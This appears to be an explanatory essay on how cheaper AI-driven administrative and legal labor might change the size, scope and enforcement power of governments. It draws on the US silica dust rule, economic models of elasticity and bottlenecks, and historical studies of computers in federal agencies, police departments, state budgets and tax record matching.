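# Cheap AI administrative labor and the growth of state rulemaking and enforcement

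## Why paperwork and legal labor limit what a state can do

Administrative labor is the clerical and legal work by which a state writes rules, keeps records, checks compliance and decides cases. A legislature can forbid a practice in one sentence, but to enforce the ban, officials have to define the practice, find the people who engage in it, write to them, hear their side and answer their appeals. State capacity, a state's ability to carry out what its laws and leaders decide, depends on money, on force and, to a large degree, on how many competent people do this work. Such people are expensive, and governments commonly have more laws than they can apply.

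In the past few years, AI systems that read and write text have taken on more of this work, and their price keeps falling. Cheap administrative labor might lead states to regulate more, punish more, employ fewer people, or change little. The outcome depends on what the cost of labor was limiting, which differs from step to step. An American rule on silica dust went through nearly all the steps.

### One rule, from statute to appeal

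Crystalline silica is a component of sand and stone. Cutting or grinding turns it into dust fine enough to enter the lungs, where it causes lung cancer and silicosis, an incurable disease. In 1970 Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which lets the Secretary of Labor set binding workplace standards through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA's first silica limits, from 1971, were based on a 1929 report on granite cutters in Vermont, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2017). In 1974 the federal research institute for workplace health recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, and OSHA asked the public whether to adopt it. In 1989 OSHA tried to update nearly all of its exposure limits at once, but the attempt failed in court three years later. OSHA made the 50-microgram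 limit binding in 2016.

In rulemaking, an agency makes binding regulations under authority from a legislature. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is the best guide to the labor involved. At the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a team of at least five people from different disciplines typically works on a standard. They meet employers' and workers' groups and assess the risk to health. Because courts require OSHA to prove feasibility industry by industry, staff and contractors must then find out, for every industry where the hazard occurs, which controls exist and whether firms could afford them. To do this they visit worksites, usually only where the employer agrees. If the team needs a survey, designing it and getting it approved by the White House budget office, the Office of Management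 and Budget (OMB), takes at least a year. The team also calculates costs and benefits. Some rules also require a panel of small businesses, and outside scientists review the evidence if the expected economic impact exceeds $500 million. The draft then goes to OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews significant rules.

OMB held the silica proposal for more than two years, according to *Rulemaking history and timeline*. OSHA could not begin notice and comment, the US procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers them before the rule is final, until September 2013. It received more than 2,000 comments with over 34,000 pages of material, National Law Review reported. According to the dates in *Status of Regulatory Efforts*, the comment period lasted five months, the hearings three weeks and the period for further submissions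 two and a half months. Staff then spent about a year and a half reading the record, redoing the economic analysis and drafting the final text. OMB took another three months. By GAO's account, OSHA staff had started work on the standard in 1997, about nineteen years before they finished.

The silica rule took longer than usual for OSHA, but not extremely so. GAO found that the 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took 93 months on average. Rulemaking can be slow outside workplace safety too. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) describes a recent revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air that changed one number but took three years, drew 700,000 comments and had a 200-page preamble.

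A shortage of labor may explain only part of this delay. The people GAO interviewed blamed the growing list of required procedures and the strictness of judicial review (a court's examination of whether an official decision or rule was lawful), both of which add staff hours. But they also blamed shifting priorities. Nine of the 58 standards had a timetable from Congress or a court, and these took 55 months on average, about half as long as the others. Congress had exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures, so the comparison is imperfect, but it still suggests that some of the delay came from rules being given low priority.

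Once a rule is final, much of the work moves to the firms that must obey it. Compliance cost is the time and money that people and firms spend obeying a rule and proving that they do. OSHA estimated this cost at just over $1 billion a year for its silica rule; a coalition of construction trade associations had estimated $4.9 billion for the proposed version. By OSHA's estimate, 64 percent of the total pays for equipment and methods that keep the dust down. Written exposure control plans account for about 4 percent, so software that wrote every plan for free would barely reduce the total.

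The small number of inspectors also limits enforcement. Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report* gives the union federation's count of 5.0 OSHA inspectors per million workers, enough to visit each workplace once every 191 years. The AFL-CIO campaigns for more inspectors, and its average doesn't reflect how OSHA targets inspections. One target was a brick plant in Watsontown, Pennsylvania, which inspectors visited on February 12, 2026. They found that workers were breathing silica above the limit and that the company had skipped yearly respirator fit tests, some exposure checks and required medical exams. OSHA's *US Department of Labor cites Pennsylvania brick manufacturer for willfully exposing workers* (2026) announced proposed penalties of $496,528 on August 26, more than six months after the visit.

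An enforcement action, meaning any official step against a suspected violation from a letter to a prosecution, combines on-site work with desk work. Somebody had to go into the Watsontown plant, but much of the rest was done at a desk: reading the company's injury records, sorting violations into "willful" and "serious", and linking the case to a missed fit test at the company's site in Augusta, Georgia, which added a repeat violation.

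The company had 15 business days to comply, ask for a conference or contest the findings. A contested case goes to a judge of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body. Any commissioner may then call the case up for review by the commission, after which the losing side can go to a federal court of appeals, according to an article on Mondaq. The commission had 12 judges in late 2025. Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) found that since 2015 the judges' review time had grown from under 18 months to more than two years, while the number of cases before them fell by more than half. Caseload alone therefore cannot explain the slowdown. While a case is under review, the employer does not have to fix the hazard or pay the fine.

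The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) had no sitting members in October 2025, when 31 cases were waiting. OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for July 2026* (2026) lists 36 cases pending, with none added or removed during the month. However quickly human or AI clerks and lawyers prepared those files, the cases would remain pending until someone with the authority to decide them did so.

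### Size, scope and power

The silica rule made the US government bigger in one sense but hardly at all in another. In *Government Growth*, the economist Robert Higgs distinguishes between a government's size, scope and power. Size is how much it spends and how many people it employs. Scope is how many matters it tries to influence or control. Power is its authority and practical ability to compel people. Higgs is a critic of big government, but the distinction is useful even to people who disagree with his politics.

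Economists usually measure a government's size because spending figures are available. US government spending rose from 7.5 percent of gross domestic product in 1913 to 32.4 percent in 1996. Spending is a poor measure of regulation, however, because private parties pay most of the costs. The billion dollars a year for silica controls, for example, never passes through the federal budget. Size, scope and power can also change at different times. Higgs gives the example of the Social Security Act of 1935, which immediately increased the government's scope and power but had no major effect on federal spending for two decades.

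He adds that growth in one dimension eventually tends to bring growth in the others. He is generalizing from a period when a government usually had to hire more people to enforce more, and AI could weaken that link. A tax office that halved its staff and doubled its audits, for example, would become smaller but more powerful. There are signs that size and technology are already moving in different directions. Caputo points out that the US government has been cutting its expert workforce while its agencies adopt AI.

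### How much more, and how much faster

Suppose an official action becomes cheaper. How many more of them will a government want? Economists describe the response by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity wanted rises when the price falls by one percent. Write it as e. If e stays constant and the cost of one action falls by a factor k, then

quantity rises by a factor of k^e, and total spending changes by a factor of k^(e−1).

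The second expression follows from the first: there are k^e times as many actions, and each costs 1/k of what it did.

Suppose an agency has a yearly budget of $500,000, which covers 10,000 warning letters at $50 each. The cost per letter then falls to $5, a reduction by a factor of k = 10.

| Elasticity e | Letters a year | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 31,600 | about $158,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 | $500,000 |
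| 1.5 | about 316,000 | about $1.58 million |

With e = 0.5, the agency sends three times as many letters and spends two thirds less. With e = 1.5, it sends over thirty times as many and spends three times as much. Extra use that eats into a saving is called a rebound. When e exceeds 1, the rebound is larger than the saving, so the lower price raises total spending. This is also called the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it.

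Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, argues that legal work belongs in this category. Chang notes that 92 percent of the civil legal problems of low-income Americans receive inadequate help or none, and says that computerized legal research, word processing and e-discovery (the electronic search of documents for lawsuits) enlarged the legal profession. Both points concern people who want a lawyer and cannot afford one. A state's demand for enforcement depends instead on budgets and politics, and the people it penalizes do not seek it out. There may be a large hidden demand for inspections among workers but much less among those who approve the funding. The elasticity therefore probably differs between, say, parking fines and dust standards, and the formula's result depends on the value used.

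The formula also fails at the extreme. If an action became entirely free, k would be infinite and so would the number of letters. In practice something else runs out first, such as violations to write about or officials to sign. A bottleneck is the step that still limits total output after other steps have become faster. Its effect has a formula too, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose a share s of the time in a process becomes k times faster and the rest stays as it was. Total speed then rises by a factor of

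1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Suppose paperwork and legal labor take up a quarter of the time needed to issue a rule. If AI makes that work ten times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1.29. Even if the work took no time at all, the factor would be only 1/0.75, or about 1.33. An average OSHA standard would then take about 70 months instead of 93.

How much time AI could save depends on which part of the rulemaking process is counted. The final silica rule came about 30 months after the September 2013 proposal, and staff spent some 18 of those months reading, analyzing and drafting. If that work had taken no time, this stage would have gone about two and a half times as fast. Measured from 1997, though, the same 18 months are roughly 8 percent of the total, and eliminating them would have sped up the rule by less than a tenth. The earlier years also included desk work, so 8 percent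 underestimates the share AI might have shortened. But drafting, which the US Department of Transportation has begun to do with AI, is only part of that desk work.

A bottleneck limits the fall in cost as well as the gain in speed, so the two formulas belong together. If AI does a quarter of the work on an inspection for free, the cost of an inspection falls by a factor of 1.33 rather than ten. Even with e = 1.5, the number of inspections grows by only about 54 percent. The largest figures in the table apply to actions that consist almost entirely of administrative labor. Letters, record checks and automatic fines come close to that, unlike a visit to a brick plant.

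### What AI can do in an office, and what it costs

The price of AI is falling so quickly that any single figure is soon out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question. Estimates vary widely with the task and method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines ranging from about threefold on one mathematics test to a possible thousandfold in the price of text at some levels of performance. Asking one question about each of the 34,000 pages in the silica record would have cost about $10,000 at Epoch's earlier price and about $14 at the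 later one. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because reading testimony is a different task from answering science questions, but they are far below the cost of a year and a half of staff time.

AI ability is harder to measure. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it put the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. These are largely software tasks with checkable answers, whereas drafting a rule's preamble is not a software task and has no checkable answer. Also, if half the citations a model drafts for an enforcement agency are wrong, the agency saves labor only if finding the wrong ones takes less work than its staff would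 have spent writing the citations.

The Remote Labor Index comes nearer to ordinary office work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published the same month, Epoch AI tested six models on work from its own staff. No model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any of the tasks. Neither test covers the casework of a government agency, which has its own files and legal duties. Together they suggest that a late-2026 model can do much of an office's production work, but that a person still has to check it. That checking is currently a strong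 candidate for the next bottleneck.

US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the 2025 inventory, which OMB updated in April 2026, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. Only 1,818 of the 2025 uses were in operation or in pilots. Of the 3,611, 445 were classed as "high-impact", which requires minimum risk controls. The Department of Health and Human Services had the most active uses, 447. Common purposes included text handling, data analysis, prediction and chatbots (Government Executive, 2026).

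The count is a weak measure of how much work AI does. One entry may be a chatbot for thousands of employees or an experiment by three. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not require agencies to list every use of off-the-shelf commercial products, so the count omits some of the ordinary office software used for administrative work. On the other hand, some of the growth reflects better reporting rather than more use. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the rise was "probably both" improved reporting and new uses, "and also NASA", whose list had grown unusually fast. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* also found that the scale and pace of adoption differ widely between agencies.

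### Spend less, do more, or do it better

A government can use whatever AI saves in three ways, and in practice it will mix them. It can spend less by cutting posts or letting them lapse, which reduces its size. It can do more of what it did before, which extends its scope or power without hiring. Australia did this with Robodebt, a scheme that automatically issued welfare debt notices. Or it can do the same work better, for example by reading every comment on a proposal with equal care or checking each citation twice.

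Better work is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it appears in neither the budget nor the number of rules and fines. Agencies may also have to do it. Chang expects clients to demand the thoroughness that AI makes possible, so that the savings go toward higher quality instead of lower costs. Judges could put the same pressure on agencies. If software can answer all 2,000 comments on a dust standard in detail, a court may come to expect that, and the agency will then need AI just to issue as many rules as before.

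## What earlier office technology did to the size of government

The cost of clerical work has fallen steeply before. Railways and telegraphs sped up orders and reports in the nineteenth century, typewriters and filing systems followed, and from the 1950s computers took over sorting and arithmetic that rooms of clerks had done. Over the same period, governments in rich countries grew from a few percent of the economy to between a third and a half of it. Economists disagree about whether cheaper clerical work caused this growth. The studies that measure computers most closely find more staff in some places and less spending in others.

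### Tullock's puzzle

In a 1995 essay reprinted in *Essays on Government Growth* (Hall and Khoo, 2021), the economist Gordon Tullock describes two regimes in US federal spending as a share of national output, using data going back to 1790. Until 1929, peacetime spending stayed at roughly 2 to 3 percent of output. It rose during wars and fell again as the government repaid its debts. From 1946 the share climbed steadily. It is unclear exactly when the first regime ended, because the Depression and the Second World War fall between the two periods.

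Tullock found the same change in four other countries. Government began to grow in Britain early in the twentieth century, in Sweden and Denmark in the 1930s, and in Italy in the 1960s. His figures cover central governments only, because local records do not go back far enough.

The long flat stretch is a problem for any theory in which government always grows. American politicians wanted votes just as much before 1930 as after, so vote-buying cannot fully explain government's growth. Wagner's law, a nineteenth-century idea that industry and cities make governments expand, would implausibly imply that the United States of the 1920s was less industrial than Germany in the 1880s. The Civil War left no lasting rise in the federal share, and the growth after 1946 was too even to look like a series of jumps. Both facts count against the ratchet theory, which Higgs defends, that government keeps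 some of its growth from each war or crisis.

Tullock leaned toward a political explanation, the spread of the welfare state that Bismarck had invented in Germany. Most of the postwar growth in government spending was payments to people. Spending on other government services stayed fairly stable as a share of output, except for the military's share, which shrank. He did not test the idea and warned that it suited his own politics.

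### Cowen's answer

In *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2021) argues that government could not grow large until the tools to run it existed. People may have wanted more from the state long before 1900, but until the late nineteenth century no organization could coordinate enough people over enough distance to provide it.

Several of the technologies in Cowen's account directly affected administrative work. Railways carried officials, troops and printed instructions to every region. The telegraph and telephone let officials in the capital question local offices and get an answer the same day. Welfare programs need retrievable records to identify and keep track of the people they pay, and the British government did not arrange its papers in files until 1868. Tax collection also became easier as more people worked for firms with fixed addresses and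 regular accounts. Technology affected the size of government through politics as well. Radio and television, for instance, drew public attention to national leaders, which raised demand for national action.

For earlier history he draws on the political scientist Samuel Finer. A traveler needed about 67 days to cross the Persian Empire and an army needed 90, so its rulers demanded tribute and obedience and left daily life alone. Ancient Egypt controlled its subjects much more closely, and Cowen credits the Nile, which carried boats downstream on the current and upstream under sail. Among modern states he contrasts Haiti, whose government accounts for under 10 percent of all consumption, with Botswana, where government is about 40 percent of the economy. (The two figures measure different things, so the gap is only indicative.)

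If the tools mattered to the growth of government, private firms should also have grown at about the same time, and they did. American railways expanded from 7,365 miles of track in 1849 to 253,152 in 1919, and the railway companies were the first very large businesses. United States Steel, formed in 1901, employed 168,000 workers and soon had a larger annual income than the US Treasury. Firms grew a few decades before governments, which Cowen attributes to their faster adoption of new technology.

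Cowen then asks how large a government could be without cars, trucks, planes, telephones, radio, television and railways. He thinks it might still be a petty tyranny, but it could not spend 40 or 50 percent of national output or reach into everyone's life daily. The thought experiment is persuasive about what a large government needs, but it is weaker evidence of what made governments grow. Removing these technologies would also make everyone much poorer, as Cowen himself says, and poor countries have little for a government to tax.

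Cowen presents technology as a necessary but not sufficient condition for the growth of government, and he takes the demand for government largely as given. He reasons that if most voters wanted a government of 5 percent of output, some candidate would run on that platform, but none does. The economist Bryan Caplan, who admires the paper, makes the assumption explicit in *Highlights from "Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?"*, where he says that people had a latent demand for big government that technology made it possible to satisfy. He adds that this demand need not have been wise.

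### War, wealth and the vote

Cowen's theory explains why government grew in nearly all Western countries and Japan within a few generations, whatever their constitutions, and why this growth had not come earlier. It explains the timing less well. The United States had more than 50,000 miles of railway by 1870, yet on Tullock's figures the federal share stayed flat for another sixty years. Cowen replies that radio, cars and telephones often spread widely only in the 1920s and 1930s, when many Western governments grew fastest. That fits the United States and Scandinavia, but the theory covers so many technologies, arriving at any time from the 1840s to the 1950s, that it can match almost any date.

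War is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Cowen points to Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, had a fairly mild depression and still built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Caplan at first found this decisive, but he withdrew his agreement in Econlib's *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered* after looking at the budget figures. During the Second World War, government's share of national output rose by 25 percentage points in Sweden and 35 in the United States. Sweden had spent heavily to stay out of the fighting, so it does not show what happens to government without the pressure of war. Caplan concludes only that the Swedish case does not refute the crisis explanation.

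Wealth is even harder to separate from technology, because the same inventions produced both. Cowen calls government partly a luxury good, meaning people want proportionally more of it as they grow richer. Factories were also easier to tax than subsistence farms, since they could not move and yielded a surplus. Another reply on Econlib adds cities, arguing that crowded people impose more burdens on one another and want more rules. All of these rose together between 1880 and 1940, so comparing a few countries over time cannot show how much each contributed to the growth of government.

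The spread of the vote is easier to test, and the evidence supports it as a partial cause at most. Government grew in Franco's Spain without democracy and in Bismarck's Germany before full democracy. Most Western countries had universal or near-universal male suffrage by the 1920s, but most of the growth in government came later. Cowen adds that property-owning white men, the typical voters of the early nineteenth century, do not favor very small government today.

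None of this evidence strictly establishes causation. It supports the modest claim that a state needs cheap communication and usable records before it can be large. A model of political resistance is more useful than a list of inventions for predicting how much larger a state will become as communication and records get even cheaper.

Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan set out such a model in the opening chapter of the volume by Hall and Khoo. Taxpayers and the beneficiaries of spending both put money into politics, and the size of the budget depends on the pressure from each side. A tax costs taxpayers more than the amount it moves, because people change their behavior to avoid it and lose something by doing so. The cost to them of one more dollar of tax is

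1 + δΔ′,

where δ measures how wasteful the tax system is and Δ′ how fast the waste grows as taxes rise. Suppose that the extra dollar costs taxpayers $1.40, and that better records and collection cut this to $1.10. Taxpayers now gain about a fifth less from stopping that dollar, so they fight it less hard, and the budget can grow.

The model also implies that if each group can lobby separately on taxes and on regulation, more efficient taxation changes the budget but not the amount of regulation. Becker and Mulligan found roughly this pattern in American data for 1890 to 1990. Regulation grew more slowly than tax revenue on each of their measures, which they call crude. They think more efficient tax collection and the growing political power of the elderly may have helped spending grow until 1980. In the 1980s, taxes kept growing while regulation grew more slowly or, on some measures, declined,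 and no single theory they considered could explain this.

### Computers in three federal agencies

By the 1980s many management writers expected computers to shrink organizations. They reasoned that middle managers and clerks mostly passed information along, and that machines could do this instead. *Information Technology and Occupational Structure* (Laudon and Marr, 1995) checked this prediction against personnel records from three agencies with very large computer systems: the Social Security Administration, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). It also drew on 155 interviews with managers, users, vendors and congressional staff.

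Between 1975 and 1990, total employment rose by 38 percent at the IRS but fell by 17 percent at Social Security. At the FBI it rose by 11 percent between 1973 and 1988. Combining these totals with clerks' share of staff suggests that the number of clerks rose by roughly 70 percent at the IRS and fell by roughly a quarter at Social Security and nearly a fifth at the FBI. Part of the change in clerk numbers reflects relabeling. Laudon and Marr estimate that up to half of the shift between occupations came from reclassifying staff, often from "clerical" to the better-paid "technical".

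The Social Security Administration's job losses look most like the result of automation. The agency increased its computing power about 65-fold between 1980 and 1991, and jobs such as filing and data entry fell from a peak of 26,000 to 12,500. However, it also lost staff in occupations that the new machines barely affected. Its systems had come close to collapse, and the White House and Congress demanded a 25 percent cut in staff in return for a large investment in new ones. The IRS did similar work with similar technology, but it grew. It collected revenue for a government in constant deficit, so presidents and legislators of both parties were glad to fund it.

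Three agencies are too few to estimate an average effect from, and the study cannot show what each would have done without computers. Still, the same kind of technology accompanied opposite changes in staff at two of them. Across all the federal jobs that Laudon and Marr classified, clerical posts fell from 441,000 in 1974 to 331,000 in 1991, while total employment rose by about 20 percent. Professional and administrative posts each grew by more than half. Some clerical work also went to contractors, whose employees are not counted in these figures.

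In 1982, Britain's Department of Health and Social Security began the Operational Strategy, a program to connect local benefit offices to central computers. Its plan assumed the computers would save about 20,000 posts. By 1989 the estimated cost had more than doubled. Most local offices got their terminals around 1990, shortly before a recession in which the number of unemployed claimants almost doubled. Because the recession also affected staffing, comparing staff numbers before and after cannot show how many posts the computers saved.

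Kraemer and King (2003), in *Information Technology and Administrative Reform*, offer an explanation for results like these, based on about thirty-five years of research by themselves and others. Senior managers decide what computers an organization buys and how it uses them. Few of these managers want to be reorganized, so they tend to choose systems that give them better information and more control. In American cities, computers strengthened whoever ran the government, whether a professional manager or a strong elected mayor.

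Promises of deeper change mostly went unfulfilled. In the 1970s, federal and local officials tried to connect the many agencies serving poor families in large cities by giving them shared computer records. The local agencies saw no benefit, and the effort died. Centralized accounting fared better because elected officials and professional managers had wanted it for decades, and computers made it possible. Kraemer and King conclude that computing helps with reforms people already expect but does not cause reform. Their evidence is mainly surveys and case studies from the United States, which show how decisions were made but measure the size of effects poorly.

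Computers also require specialist staff. By the mid to late 1980s, federal agencies employed more than 100,000 computing specialists and spent over $15 billion a year on computerization. This added staff and spending offset at least part of any saving in clerks.

### Computers in police departments

The best source with a larger sample is a study of American police, *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Garicano and Heaton 2007). It combines a recurring federal survey for 1987 to 2003 with FBI data on crime and arrests. About 8,600 police agencies appear at least once, and more than 1,800 appear in four or more survey years. Garicano and Heaton counted how many of nine tasks, such as dispatching cars or storing arrest records, each agency did by computer, and converted the count to an index from 0 to 1. The average index rose from 0.11 to 0.64 over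 the period.

The main analysis tracks each department over time to test whether those that computerized faster also changed faster in other ways, after adjusting for workload and nationwide trends. Going from no computerized tasks to all nine was associated with 6 to 9 percent more staff. Few departments changed that much, and the estimates imply staff growth of about 3 to 5 percent for the average rise in the index.

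The additional staff were largely technical. The share of employees in technical support rose by 4 to 7 percentage points with full computerization, and new recruits received at least 100 more hours of training. Departments also had more written policies. A federal grant program paid for technology meant to move officers from desks to the street, but the share of staff in field operations did not rise. Departments did not solve more crimes either, as the clearance rate (arrests divided by reported offenses) barely changed.

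Recorded crime did increase, by about 10 percent, in police departments that began to keep their records by computer. Garicano and Heaton found the effect for larceny, which often goes unrecorded, but not for homicide or car theft, which the police nearly always hear about. The most likely explanation is that officers filed more reports once filing became easier, while the amount of crime apparently stayed the same.

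The correlation between computers and extra staff is more certain than a causal link, because departments that were already growing might simply have bought more computers. Garicano and Heaton found little sign that staff grew before computers arrived. The pattern also held in cities with shrinking populations and after controlling for equipment budgets. They also tried two instrumental variables, factors that should affect computerization without directly affecting staffing: the share of workers in the state who used computers, and whether a department issued body armor. Both are questionable, and the resulting estimate for staff is positive but too imprecise to settle the question. Garicano and Heaton conclude that computers most likely did affect how departments were organized, which seems fair. Among studies of computers and government staffing, theirs comes closest to a causal result,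 though it falls well short of an experiment.

Compstat was an exception to the poor results on crime. It began in New York in 1994 and combined computerized crime maps with regular meetings at which commanders had to answer for their districts. Departments that adopted its main elements together had clearance rates about 2 percentage points higher, against an average of 22 percent, while each element alone made little or no positive difference. This compares different departments, so good management might explain both the adoption and the higher clearance rates. Still, the result suggests that the savings or gains from office technology depend on what managers change along with it.

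### Technology budgets and state spending

The most optimistic estimates come from American state governments. Pang, Tafti and Krishnan (2016), in *Do CIO IT Budgets Explain Bigger or Smaller Governments?*, studied the budgets of chief information officers (CIOs), the officials in charge of a state's central computing. Each additional dollar in a CIO's budget was associated with as much as $3.49 less in total state spending. If the IT spending caused that reduction, few other public investments could match its return.

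*Information Technology and Value Creation in the Public Sector Organizations* (Pang 2011), an earlier version of the work, describes the method. It uses 190 observations from 44 states over five years. The statistical model accounts for each state's past spending, since last year's spending predicts much of this year's. In that version, a rise in technology budgets equal to 1 percent of a state's economy was associated with a fall in state spending of about 3.5 percent of the economy.

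In theory the effect could go either way, and Pang gives reasons for both. Automation lets a state provide the same services with fewer inputs. But if services become cheaper voters may ask for more of them, and if agencies become easier to deal with people may be willing to pay more tax for what they offer. Better information can also restrain officials. In a model that Pang takes from earlier work by Banks, an agency knows the true cost c of a program and the legislature does not. The legislature can find out, but only through an audit that costs k. For programs that cost well below their value to voters, the agency asks for

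c + k.

An agency pads its budget request by the price of an audit, because a larger request would make the audit worth paying for. If a program costs $10 million and an audit costs $1 million, the agency asks for $11 million. If electronic accounts cut the cost of an audit to $200,000, the agency would ask for $10.2 million, even if the program were no cheaper to run.

The estimate is still a correlation, but the Fox School of Business, where Pang worked, announced that states "could stand to save" $3.49 for every dollar, which goes further than the published abstract. A governor who wants a leaner state may cut programs and centralize computing in the same year. Centralizing also moves existing technology spending from departments into the CIO's budget, so that budget grows without any new technology. Controlling for past spending does not fully remove either problem. The budgets also come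 from unusual years, 2001 to 2005, when states went through a recession and a recovery.

Related estimates by the same researchers vary, partly because they measure different things. Pang, Tafti and Krishnan (2014), in *Information Technology and Administrative Efficiency in U.S. State Governments*, measured how close states came to the lowest possible cost for the services they provided, and found gains of $1.13 for each additional dollar of technology budget per head. Pang (2015) puts the reduction in current expenses and capital depreciation at $4.05, and notes that it depends on how much authority the legislature gives the CIO. The $1.13 estimate comes closest to measuring whether computers made the same work cheaper, and it implies that they saved slightly more than they cost. Much of the larger figure would then have to come from states doing less, or from the kinds of coincidence just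 described.

### Staff, spending and rules since 1950

Federal personnel, budget and publishing records show that three measures of government have moved differently since computers arrived. The Code of Federal Regulations is the official collection of federal rules in force. The figures are rounded, and employment includes postal workers.

| Year | Federal civilian employees | Federal spending as a share of GDP | Pages in the Code of Federal Regulations |
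|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.0 million | 15% | 10,000 |
| 1980 | 2.8 million | 21% | 102,000 |
| 2010 | 2.8 million | 23% | 165,000 |

Federal employment grew by about 40 percent in sixty years, while the population doubled. Federal spending rose by half as a share of a much larger economy, and the rulebook became more than sixteen times as long. Computers may have let a given number of officials pay more people and administer more rules. But part of the difference arises because state employees and contractors do much of the work that federal money pays for. Page count is also a poor measure of regulation, because a short rule can affect more firms, and more severely, than a long one.

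The Code grew more slowly once office computers spread, which suggests that they were not the main cause of its growth. It grew by about 8 percent a year between 1950 and 1980, when agencies had mainframes for payments and statistics but most officials still drafted on typewriters. Over the next thirty years, as word processors and then the internet reached every desk, it grew by about 1.6 percent a year. Typing had evidently not been holding rulemaking back. The first period included a wave of environmental, safety and consumer laws, among them the act behind the silica standard, and the second began with a president who had promised less regulation. Growth after 1980 might have been even slower without easier drafting, but these figures cannot show whether it would have been.

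Cowen links technology to larger government and Pang links it to smaller government, but they compare different things. Cowen compares a world that has railways, telephones and files with one that lacks them, over more than a century. Pang and his coauthors compare states that all have computers already, over five years in which their main programs hardly changed. The same technology can make a program possible in one decade and cheaper to run in the next. In terms of the elasticity formula, demand may respond weakly to lower costs while the list of programs stays fixed, so that total spending falls, but respond strongly once legislators have had time to add programs.

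Pang and his coauthors themselves argue that new technology also makes economic life more complicated and calls for more government, according to Computerworld. They cite new federal offices for cybersecurity and consumer finance as examples.

Both effects can occur within a single agency. By the early 1990s, Social Security kept earnings records on more than 200 million people and sent out over 40 million checks a month, which no government could have done with ledgers and couriers. It had also just cut its staff from over 80,000 to about 65,000 while installing new computers. Payments kept growing because they depended on how many Americans were retired and what Congress had promised them.

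## How record matching and automatic decisions multiplied enforcement before AI

Computers helped Social Security pay more people with fewer clerks, and they can also find people who paid too little tax or received too much in benefits. Record matching means comparing two sets of records by computer to find people whose entries disagree. Once an agency holds both sets, comparing a million people costs little more than comparing a thousand. Working out why the entries disagree is the expensive part. Some agencies kept doing that work, while others sent out demands and left the recipients to explain the mismatch.

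### Tax returns

American employers report each worker's yearly wages to the government, and banks do the same with interest. IRS computers compare these reports with the taxpayer's return. If a return leaves out $3,000 of interest, a program called the Automated Underreporter flags it. An examiner usually screens the case, because the income may appear on a different line. If the mismatch remains, the IRS mails a CP2000 notice, which proposes a new tax bill and gives the taxpayer about 30 days to agree or explain. Someone who does not answer gets a formal notice with 90 days to go to the Tax Court, after which the IRS can collect.

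The IRS audited about 1.6 million individual returns in fiscal year 2010, or 1.1 percent of those filed, according to the *IRS Data Book*. It conducted most of these audits by mail, and only about 340,000 were the fuller kind done in the field. It also closed more than 4 million underreporter cases that year, roughly twelve for every field audit. These record-matching cases are much narrower than audits, because each concerns only a few items of income and cannot test a deduction or find cash that nobody reported.

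Matching also affects people who never get a letter. In its tax gap estimates for 2014 to 2016, the IRS put misreporting at about 1 percent of wages and 55 percent of income that no third party reports, such as small-business income. Employers also withhold tax from wages, which explains part of the difference. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues separated the causes better through an experiment with random audits in Denmark. They found almost no evasion on income reported by third parties and a good deal on self-reported income. Whether a third party reported the income mattered much more than the taxpayer's personal characteristics.

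A small change in paperwork can make a rule easier to enforce. Starting with their 1987 tax returns, American parents had to give a Social Security number for each dependent aged five or over, and that year's returns claimed about seven million fewer dependents. Many of the missing dependents had evidently been invented, though not all, because the same tax reform also changed other rules on exemptions.

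Tax matching still depended on staff. When Congress cut the IRS's budget during the 2010s, the number of matching cases fell along with the number of audits, though computers kept finding far more mismatches than examiners could pursue.

### From the counter to the system designer

The Dutch government went further and let computers issue decisions. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis 2002) describes this change, using student grants and traffic fines as examples. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the citizen and has some freedom in judging the case. When offices put their forms and decision rules on computers, the official became what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucrat, who still handled cases but mostly entered data and followed the program. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles ordinary cases from beginning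 to end, and the remaining staff design the system, manage it or help people who have trouble with it.

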